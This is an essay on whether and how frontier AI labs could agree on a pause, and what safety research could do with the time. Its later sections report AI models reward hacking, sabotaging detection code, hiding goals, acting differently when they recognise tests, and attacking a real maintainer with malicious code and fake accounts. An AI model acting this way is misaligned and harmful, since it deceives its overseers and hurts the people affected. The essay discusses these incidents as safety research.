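The labs talk as though they were in a stag hunt, where each would prefer to pause if the others did. In June, Anthropic made a pause conditional on labs in several countries stopping too. Such statements are weak evidence, because a lab that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to pause and so would have reason to sound willing. The financial incentives suggest that a lab would prefer to keep going even if the others paused. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares to the public.

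A lab's view of the danger matters as much as the size of the market. Winning is worth much less to a lab that thinks a rushed model might escape its control, so sincere fear can lower its payoff from 5 to 3. But one frightened lab isn't enough for a pause, because if its rival still expects a payoff of 5, the rival will race, and the frightened lab, knowing this, will race too.

Trust is harder when more labs are involved. If a lab has four rivals, each 90% likely to pause independently of the others, the chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a single racing lab is enough to spoil the pause, that is just below the two-thirds chance a lab needs in the easier case.

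### How checking changes the odds

Now suppose labs can inspect each other, and an inspector has probability q of catching a cheating lab before it has gained much. Suppose also that the deceived lab then goes back to racing, so each lab ends up with 2.

Take the harder case, in which undetected cheating pays 5. Cheating on a paused rival is now worth 5(1 − q) + 2q on average, or 5 − 3q. Inspection also protects the honest lab, which used to get 0 when its rival raced and now gets 2q. Putting both changes into the comparison, pausing is better when

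p > 2(1 − q) / (1 + q)

With no inspection, a lab should never pause, because p would have to be greater than 2 and a probability can't exceed 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, a lab should pause once it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause, as in the easier case. If they catch three-quarters, the threshold falls to 29%. These figures depend on invented payoffs, but they show that inspectors don't have to catch every cheat to make a pause worth joining.

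The Internet Governance Project objects that even reliable detection would be useless, because nobody could force a powerful government to comply. In this example nobody has to, because a lab that cheats loses its advantage when the other lab starts racing again. That works only if inspectors are likely to catch the cheating early, since a lab with a year's secret progress would keep most of what it had gained.

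### What embedded evaluators can see

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would do this checking. These are outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. They would check that the lab follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess how the lab trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. They could also use their access to find out which training runs were using the chips and what the research staff were working on, which nobody could learn from the lab's public releases.

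*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators get the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The right to publish is essential to an agreed pause, because rivals gain no confidence from inspectors who can't share what they find.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. American regulators keep permanent teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question staff. Unlike Anthropic's evaluators, who are there at the company's invitation, bank examiners are public officials with legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

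Bank supervision also shows that inspectors can find a problem and still fail to get it fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Embedded evaluators would miss anything that happened outside the labs that admitted them. In June, Anthropic warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Futurism). Large runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide completely, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a data centre's chips are training a new model or serving customers. Evaluators would also struggle to police ideas, because a researcher who thought of a better training method during a pause could wait and use it afterwards.

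Even if a lab cooperates, evaluators might test a different version of a model from the one it releases. Alaga and Schuett point out that this happened with GPT-4, when outside auditors examined a version that OpenAI did not release. Their proposed remedies include comparing the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions and having the computing provider check a digital fingerprint of the weights. A lab could also train its models to pass the tests, which is easier if it knows the questions beforehand. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often would make this harder, though not impossible.

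Anthropic has gone furthest so far in giving evaluators access. Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. By then a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. OpenAI has promised the same kind of access. The six-day outside inquiry into OpenAI's July incident was useful, but an inquiry like that would not reveal a secret training run three months later.

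If both companies admitted the same evaluators, they would be close to having a mutual auditor. Amodei gives METR as an example of a suitable team. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought only ARC Evals, which later became METR, seemed able to do the job. The companies would still have to let the auditor warn their rivals, and promise to pause when it gave such a warning.

### Why competition law stands in the way

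An agreement between competitors to stop improving their products is the kind of agreement competition law exists to prevent. In the European Union, a treaty provision, Article 101(1), forbids companies to make agreements that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

An agreement to pause may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court held that nobody could defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. Labs that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim.

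Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not competition lawyers, suggest some ways around the problem. Each lab could promise separately to pause under certain conditions, without discussing its plans with the others. A mutual auditor could tell the other labs when one fails a test, so that competitors don't have to speak to each other. They also advise labs not to agree on prices or output in ways that would bring them profit, and not to retaliate against companies that stay out. Following this advice would weaken a pause. Labs that can't discuss their plans find it harder to build the trust that the two-lab example calls for, and retaliation is one of the few ways they can enforce a deal themselves.

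Amodei concedes that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and wants government support for it. Alaga and Schuett raise the possibility of a limited antitrust exemption, like those other industries have received on matters of public importance. American law already offers some weaker forms of relief. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. But the letter does not stop customers or competitors from suing for triple damages. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it gives companies a defence against such suits when they act under a voluntary agreement the government has sponsored for national defence.

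There are good reasons to keep any exemption narrow. Karpf asks whether anyone should let the AI industry police itself, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down. A pause agreed today would freeze the market with Anthropic in front. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, but it gives officials reason to review the terms of a deal before exempting it, and to make sure it covers dangerous work and not prices.

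### Should one lab stop alone?

Without an agreement, a lab that considers frontier AI dangerous has to decide by itself whether to stop. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in "Against SURA" that it is a mistake to demand that the more careful labs stop alone. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander uses the term for the view that companies worried about alignment must stop even if they expect others to race on, that their worried employees should quit, and that worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do.

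Alexander's first choice is still a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen and wants to keep a fallback, Plan C. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue, mocks an opponent who answers every proposal for a mutual pause as though it were unilateral.

In Plan C, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a dangerous way, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. If those safety-minded companies stopped now, or lost their most safety-minded staff, nobody would be left to carry out the plan.

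In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) sides with Alexander. He argues that precautions take time and money that only a company with a lead can spare. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so a pause now would waste the lead before anyone needed it. His argument about timing depends heavily on that forecast, and Amodei fears very large damage, though not extinction, within 6 to 12 months.

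Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race. In both, people who believe they are the good side speed up to get there before the bad side. He prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and any lab can persuade itself that it is the careful one.

In a reply reproduced in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that he too wants a bargain. He would like a pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that those companies might not agree. But he rejects pressing the better side to surrender when bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

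Pace instead compares the situation to a safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because a rival is building one and it considers its own people more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. The two analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine, but a careful lab that built superintelligence might still lose control of it. Alexander's case is therefore strong only if careful labs are much more likely than others to build a safe system.

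The careful labs' lead would also have to be long enough. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues, however, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If they are right, the last-minute pause in Plan C would be far too short.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that the world needs a fallback, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that moderate pressure on labs to stop would damage that fallback, and he thinks that people who quit and explain why do raise awareness. In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put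 the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. The resignation attracted attention, but it is harder to tell whether it changed any lab's plans.

The most useful reply is *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), which defends a kind of pause that "Against SURA" mostly leaves aside. One leading lab would announce that it had stopped capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the other labs didn't follow, it would resume training. The lab would risk part of its lead, but it would keep its staff and could compete again.

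In the two-lab example, once one lab has visibly paused, its rival no longer has to guess whether it will. A rival that would get 3 by racing and 4 by pausing will then pause too, so going first solves the problem of trust. If the rival would get 5 by racing, it will race, and the first lab will have lost some of its lead without getting a pause in return. A conditional pause therefore lets a lab find out which kind of rival it has while giving up fairly little.

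The experiment isn't simple, however. Irving notes that a lab would have to act on ambiguous evidence about whether others had really followed suit, which companies seldom do well. Irving therefore disputes Alexander's view that it would be easier to get companies to agree to a conditional pause than to stop unconditionally.

Amodei thinks one company can influence the rest through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Altman was also quick to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators, promising to match its commitment on the day it was announced. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than giving up months of training.

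Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, much as Irving recommends. Unlike Irving's pause, though, the delay lets other capability research continue. Anthropic announced it only on 30 November, so it is too early to know whether rivals will respond.

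### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused dangerous research before. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two such pauses among moratoria that ended quickly, though one lasted about seven months and the other more than three years.

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Berg later said that scientists everywhere complied.

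They used the time to work out safety rules. Working groups sorted experiments by risk and proposed precautions for each level. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to debate the proposals. They agreed to lift the pause for most experiments, provided that laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. For riskier work, they wanted specially weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they kept a few experiments off limits.

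The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into official guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as scientists gained experience and came to think the risks were smaller than people had feared. The pause delayed scientists by less than a year, and by 1978 they had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria.

The other pause concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause their work voluntarily. The government imposed this pause, which covered only research it funded.

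Officials spent the next three years on a formal review. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a study of about a thousand pages on the risks and benefits, the National Academies held two public meetings, and a federal advisory board made recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 the health department introduced a panel to review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them, and lifted the pause the same day. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects over the following years, and critics complained that too few proposals reached it. The argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind.

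Scientists agreed to the 1974 pause themselves and kept to it without inspectors. That makes it seem the more hopeful model for AI labs, but in terms of the two-lab example, the scientists had much less to gain by racing while others paused. Most of them relied on public grants and on publishing their results, so a biologist who carried on in secret would have had trouble getting credit for the work and might have lost funding. There was hardly any industry yet, and the pause didn't affect most of biology. AI labs spend private money, can profit from work they never publish, and would be pausing the research their business depends on.

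The biologists also had a good idea of what a solution would look like. They could weaken the bacteria and seal the laboratory without first making more dangerous organisms, and they already knew techniques for containing microbes. Nobody knows how to contain an AI system much more capable than the people guarding it, and some of the tests that evaluators need are themselves risky. Alaga and Schuett compare some tests for dangerous capabilities to gain-of-function research, because the evaluator tries to bring out the dangerous behaviour.

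## What safety research can do with the time

AI researchers, unlike the biologists of 1974, would have to invent many of their precautions during a pause, so the value of the pause would depend on how much they learned before it ended.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says safe development depends on three abilities. Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A pause is a form of restraint. It doesn't make models safer by itself, and it helps only if researchers use the extra months to make safety progress or improve risk evaluation.

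The argument that a pause buys safety therefore has five premises:

1. Safety research is short of time, and not only of ideas or willingness.
2. Researchers can do useful work on models that already exist.
3. People and computing power will move to that work.
4. The results will carry over to later, stronger models.
5. Researchers will be able to tell when they have succeeded.

### Is time what safety research lacks?

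Carlsmith argues that making a new generation of AI safe takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough of it at some dangerous stage. He grants that opponents of slowing down can deny that humanity's survival could realistically depend on it. But to the extent that they admit it could, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in that case.

The shortage of time is clearest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In a 2025 essay, Amodei compared the field's goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. By the time a team has spent a year studying one model, its lab may have replaced that model twice.

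OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a small example of time well spent. During limited use of a new model trained for very long tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also rebuilt its monitoring to judge where a whole series of actions was heading, rather than only whether each action was allowed. OpenAI found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it was assessing its own work. Steps like these take time and have to happen in order. Nobody could have written those tests before the failures happened, or checked the repair before staff used the model again.

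Sceptics can reply that the field lacks ideas more than time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe a lab can make AI acceptably safe through excellent execution and a moderate amount of caution. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. The value of a pause depends mainly on this disagreement. An extra year would help a great deal if the remaining work is mostly careful engineering, but if nobody yet has a method that would work on systems far more capable than people, the field needs a discovery that nobody can schedule.

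Lifland and his colleagues lean towards the second view. They doubt that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research.

The doubts of Lifland's group are a reason not to promise that a short pause would be enough, but a year can still be useful even if it is too short to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects the first years of a slowdown to be the most valuable, because researchers would start with the easiest problems that nobody has had time for. The field also learns mainly from experiments, so it is short of ideas partly because researchers haven't had enough time to run them.

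### The gold mine and the last pause

Amodei, who thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense, now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Unlike the models of 2023, today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related argument against pausing in the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises. Belrose thought the field had already been through something like a pause, because before large language models researchers had nothing resembling a general AI to experiment on, so they theorised instead. In Belrose's view, the resulting work, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, was wrong and left behind dead-end ideas that still confused people. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Bostrom got some things right and had described something like the direction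 alignment research later took.

The record of those years is better than Belrose allows. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI on human judgements. People compared pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and the AI was trained to behave in ways that network predicted people would prefer. The researchers tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Labs later used it, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn raw language models into helpful assistants.

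Alignment researchers could do valuable work before large models existed, provided they had a system that showed the problem they were studying. A simulated robot learning to do a backflip was good enough for studying how to teach a machine what people want, but it was no use for studying how a group of agents might deceive its overseers.

By that standard, Belrose's argument is much weaker against a pause today than it was in 2023, since current agents have attacked strangers' computers and tried to hack their own graders. Researchers don't need a stronger model to start work on failures they can already see, even though someone in 2029 may well compare the models of 2026 to bacteria too.

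### Work that researchers could do now

Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Most of the technical work that people propose for a pause addresses one of these three factors or the protection of model weights.

Interpretability has had both successes and disappointments. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal of exploiting the known biases of the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only chat with the model did not. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a popular tool for splitting a network's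 activity into separate concepts did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on the tool. All of this research can be done on existing models, but it requires full access to a capable one, which outside researchers get only if a lab grants it or publishes the weights.

Researchers can also study how training produces bad behaviour. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable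 in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated.

Experiments like that one need a raw model and enough chips to repeat its post-training many times, but not a larger pretraining run. If the parties to a pause banned all reinforcement learning on their best models, they would also ban some of the most useful safety research.

Researchers can also build alignment tests on current models, as OpenAI did after its failures. Securing the weights requires engineers, locked-down hardware and tighter access rules, but no new model. It also protects the pause, because a thief who copied the weights could continue developing the model without having agreed to pause.

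Researchers need stronger models to study abilities that no existing model has and to confirm that a method works on the next generation. Most of the proposed work can therefore start now, but that confirmation has to wait until development resumes.

### The surgical pause

If stronger models make better research subjects, it might be wise to save a pause for later. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten found nobody in the 2023 debate who would defend a plain six-month pause starting immediately. Most people thought labs would spend more than six months preparing their next big training run anyway.

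In a "surgical pause," as Alexander calls it, the leader in AI development stops just before AI becomes dangerous and uses its lead to work on safety. Supporters prefer that moment because researchers would then have the most advanced models they can safely study. The leader could act alone, though an agreement would give researchers more time.

Alexander points out that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how far ahead the leader is. Supporters answer that labs should estimate both very conservatively, which in practice means pausing earlier and for less time than the ideal plan suggests.

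Another difficulty, which has grown since 2023, is that the models most useful for studying deception are also the most able to deceive researchers. Researchers can learn more from a model that can recognise a test than from one that can't, but its results are harder to trust. Waiting for the perfect moment to pause also means that researchers would begin their longest projects last. A lab that wanted a surgical pause would do better to have its tests, tools and staff ready beforehand, and to use the pause for questions that only its newest model could answer.

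### Will people and chips move to safety?

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is already moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related projects. Their skills are relevant because someone who has built training tasks knows a lot about how a model might cheat on them.

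When OpenAI cut back its work on Astra-class models in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models because nobody had committed it to safety research. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic's delay was a natural gap between pretraining runs that the company would fill with post-training.

The parties to a pause could agree in advance on a share of staff and chips for safety research, and evaluators inside the labs could check the figures. But safety research is hard to define. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as alignment research and then made chatbots good enough to sell. Much other work on getting models to follow instructions also serves both safety and product development, so a lab could meet its quota partly by relabeling existing work.

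New staff also need direction. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and a hundred engineers new to the field will rely on them heavily. Good leadership could easily matter more than a few extra months, because a badly run pause might produce many experiments on minor questions.

### Five times the staff, four rounds a year

If a lab with 1,000 researchers raises the share working on safety from 10% to 50%, it goes from 100 safety researchers to 500. One year of the pause then provides as much safety labour as five ordinary years.

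Suppose an experiment takes three months to design, run and analyse, and each round of experiments depends on the results of the last. A lab could then complete 20 rounds in five ordinary years but only four in a one-year pause, however many people it hired.

The effect depends on the kind of problem. Imagine one that takes a chain of four discoveries, each building on the one before, and suppose that any single experiment has a 10% chance of making the next discovery. The 100 researchers can run five experiments at once, and the 500 can run 25. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given round is

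1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% for the small team, and 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% for the large one.

To finish within a year, a team has to succeed in all four rounds. The small team has about a 3% chance of that and the large team about 74%, so the extra staff help a great deal. But given five ordinary years, the small team would have about a 99% chance. If the problem needed a fifth discovery, the small team would still have a 96% chance over five years, while the large team could not finish in one year because it would have only four rounds.

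The probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds for any research in which results build on each other. Extra people make each round more likely to succeed without adding rounds. The example assumes five times as many chips, since running 25 experiments takes five times the computing power of running 5. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, five times as many people with the same number of chips would speed up research only about 2.4-fold.

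A short pause therefore suits work that many people can do in parallel, such as securing weights, building hundreds of test environments or examining several models for the same fault. It is poorly suited to research in which each step depends on the last, since a six-week delay covers only half of one round in this example. Labs that expect to pause could gain more by starting slow projects now with a few people than by putting many people on them later.

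### Will the results carry over?

Safety findings from weak models have a good chance of carrying over to strong ones if they concern processes that both share, such as how reinforcement learning rewards cheating, but are less likely to if they concern what a particular model tends to do. Biologists have similarly learned a great deal from bacteria, though nothing about human psychology. In *E. coli* they worked out how a cell switches a gene on and off, and the principle held for animals, where the details are more complicated.

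Labs keep their old models, so researchers can test whether a safety method carries over to later generations without training a new model. A team can develop the method on one generation and then try it on a later one that the team hasn't worked with.

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran a related experiment to test whether a weak supervisor could train a much stronger model. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled the answers to a set of language tasks, making many mistakes, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 performed far better than the weaker model, and with the best method it came close to GPT-3.5. The approach worked much less well when the task was to judge a chatbot's answers, which is closer to what human supervisors will have to do.

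Some evidence also suggests that the next generation of models may not behave drastically worse. In *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost*, one contributor argues that models' skill at software engineering and mathematics is growing faster than their misalignment or their ability to carry out covert sabotage. Nobody has found a scaling law by which misalignment predictably worsens as capabilities improve. The same writer concedes that good alignment tests don't exist yet, and without them a slow worsening would be hard to see.

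The most serious worry is that a safety method will rely on some feature of current models that stronger models lack. For example, many labs monitor their models by reading their written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what the models will do.

Developers outside the paused labs might also build stronger models. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal discussion, antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs, calls science during a pause a "pipe dream". Antra thinks that a serious threat of regulation would scatter capability research across untracked computers, and that someone would break any rules on training within three or four years. If so, researchers at the paused labs might spend years learning to align one kind of model while somebody else built another. The forecast is speculative, but it gives labs a good reason to publish their safety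 results during a pause, so that whoever builds the next models can use them.

### Telling success from good behaviour

The premise about recognising success is the weakest of the five. In 2023 Belrose saw it as a good sign that labs had taught chatbots to behave, for instance by refusing to say racist things. Others answered that a model might say nice things to the people with power over it while pursuing different goals. Astral Codex Ten recorded the question as unresolved.

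Experiments since then support the doubters. MacDiarmid's team gave its cheating model ordinary training from human feedback. The model then behaved well in conversations that resembled that training but remained misaligned when it worked on longer tasks as an agent, so testing it only through chat would have missed the problem.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had more success in 2025, but couldn't be sure how much. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to read and reason about rules against covert action. Across a wide range of tests, its rate of secretly breaking rules or withholding information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced its misbehaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore vanish when the model believes nobody is testing it.

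The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a different gap in 2026. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test.

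Not everyone thinks such incidents reveal a model's goals. One commentator quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, vogel, compares the evaluators to people who lock a problem drinker in a liquor store and then announce that he is a violent drunk. In ordinary use, vogel finds, the same models avoid situations that might tempt them. That may be true, and a year of patient experiments that change one feature of the situation at a time could help settle the question. Until then, a good or bad score may reflect the test as much as the model.

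Even a perfect score from an honest model would leave some doubt about its safety. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. A lab whose agents carried out a million tasks a day might then see up to 1,000 failures a day, and a single failure of the wrong kind might cause serious harm.

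Blind audits like those Marks ran are the best way forward. If one team plants faults in 20 models and another finds 19 of them, the lab can measure its auditors' success rate, which is much better than a general impression that its models seem fine. Faults that arise naturally might be harder to find than planted ones, so the measured rate is probably too high. The lab also shouldn't be the only judge. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

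### When AI does much of the research

AI could do what extra staff cannot, which is to fit more rounds into a year. Take the three-month experiment again and suppose that its 13 weeks consist of six for design and coding, four for training and running models, and three for checking the results. If AI did some of these jobs ten times as fast, the year would look like this:

| Who does the work | Design and coding | Running | Checking | Complete rounds in a year |
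|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 |
| AI designs and codes, people check | 0.6 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 6 |
| AI designs, codes and checks | 0.6 weeks | 4 weeks | 0.3 weeks | 10 |

Chips limit how fast this research can go, because even infinitely fast researchers would have to wait four weeks for each run. Most of the remaining gain comes from letting AI do the checking, but that is the job people have the most reason to keep. In MacDiarmid's experiment, the model that sabotaged code was working on a tool for catching models like itself. An AI doing safety research with a similar fault could do damage without an elaborate plan, because it might just have learned to produce results that look convincing to whoever grades them.

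In *Would you agree that AI R&D and datacenter security are safety-critical domains?*, one contributor describes an "alignment uncanny valley" in which models fail rarely enough that people are tempted to trust them with sensitive work, but nobody can reduce the failure rate as much as they would like. Anthropic may be entering that valley now that Claude leads a growing share of its research, though still under human supervision.

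Carlsmith puts automated alignment research at the centre of his plans because human researchers are too few and too slow for the harder versions of the problem. He adds that even when AI does most or all of the work, it still needs time to do it. If the parties to a pause want this help, the terms have to allow for it, including access to capable models and enough chips to run them in large numbers.

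This conflicts with the quickest way to slow progress, which is to keep new models out of AI research. Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid the conflict. As quoted by Lifland, he suggests that for the first 60 to 90 days nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. That wording would still let safety researchers use the company's strongest model for their own research, and they would have time for one or two rounds at the fastest speed in the table. The 14-day period that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment is too short for even one round.

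Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, would use the time to make humans more intelligent first, because they think even today's most brilliant people aren't clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any approach that relies on biological brains to take a long time, perhaps more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the techniques, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying a human brain into software might be faster with help from AI, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He thinks building safe AI researchers is more promising.

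### Research during a technical plateau

A plateau would help safety researchers by giving them more time to study each model. An interpretability team could spend two years on a single system without it becoming obsolete, while millions of customers would uncover faults that tests had missed. Labs that couldn't sell a more capable model would have a commercial reason to sell a more dependable one, so they might fund some alignment work, particularly on agents that ignore instructions or cheat on tasks. They would have less reason to fund research on dangers that customers never see.

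Most of the effort would go into ending the plateau, however, so safety work might get far more calendar time than in an agreed one-year pause but only its usual 10% of the researchers. In the example of the four discoveries, safety staff would still be better off than in the pause if the plateau lasted five years. If it lasted one year, their chance of finishing would be 3%, and they would have no way of knowing how long it would last.

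Safety results from a plateau might also carry over less well than results from an agreed pause. After a pause, labs would probably resume with methods much like their old ones, although they would have had time to think of new ones. A plateau caused by a lack of ideas ends when somebody finds a different way to build AI, and the more the new method differs from the old one, the less the earlier safety research would apply to the next models.

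## How long a pause should last and how it should end

The parties to an agreed pause have to decide how long it will last, whereas a technical plateau lasts until somebody removes the obstacle. The right length depends on how much time safety research needs, how long the parties can stop before rivals catch up, and how much the delay harms people who would have benefited from better AI. Even people who agree that AI is dangerous differ by decades on how long a pause should last.

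### How much time the research needs

Amodei's extra year or two is far shorter than the many years Lifland's group thinks necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote in 2023 that even decades might not be enough. He expected securing AI systems against theft could take years, and thought nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come.

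Some of this disagreement is about how much risk should remain when the pause ends. Amodei wants to reduce the risk greatly, whereas Karnofsky would keep the world paused until AI development could continue with negligible risk of catastrophe. Two people who agree about how fast research reduces risk could therefore want pauses of very different lengths. If each year of research halved the remaining risk, for example, cutting a 20% risk to 10% would take one year, but cutting it to 0.1% would take almost eight.

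The limits Amodei has proposed so far would delay AI progress by less than a year. Lifland estimates that keeping each new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would let a regulator lengthen the waiting period substantially, and the regulator would have to do so to gain the time he wants.

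### The lead as a time budget

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He now writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The same share of that lead, a quarter, would be about six to thirteen weeks. Even the whole lead would be at most a year, the shorter end of his "year or two".

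*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also puts the American lead over China in research at a few months. But Parrack, of the research group Forethought, argues that the lead in computing power matters more, and that the United States is several years ahead there, with about nine times as much as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a similar figure of ten times.

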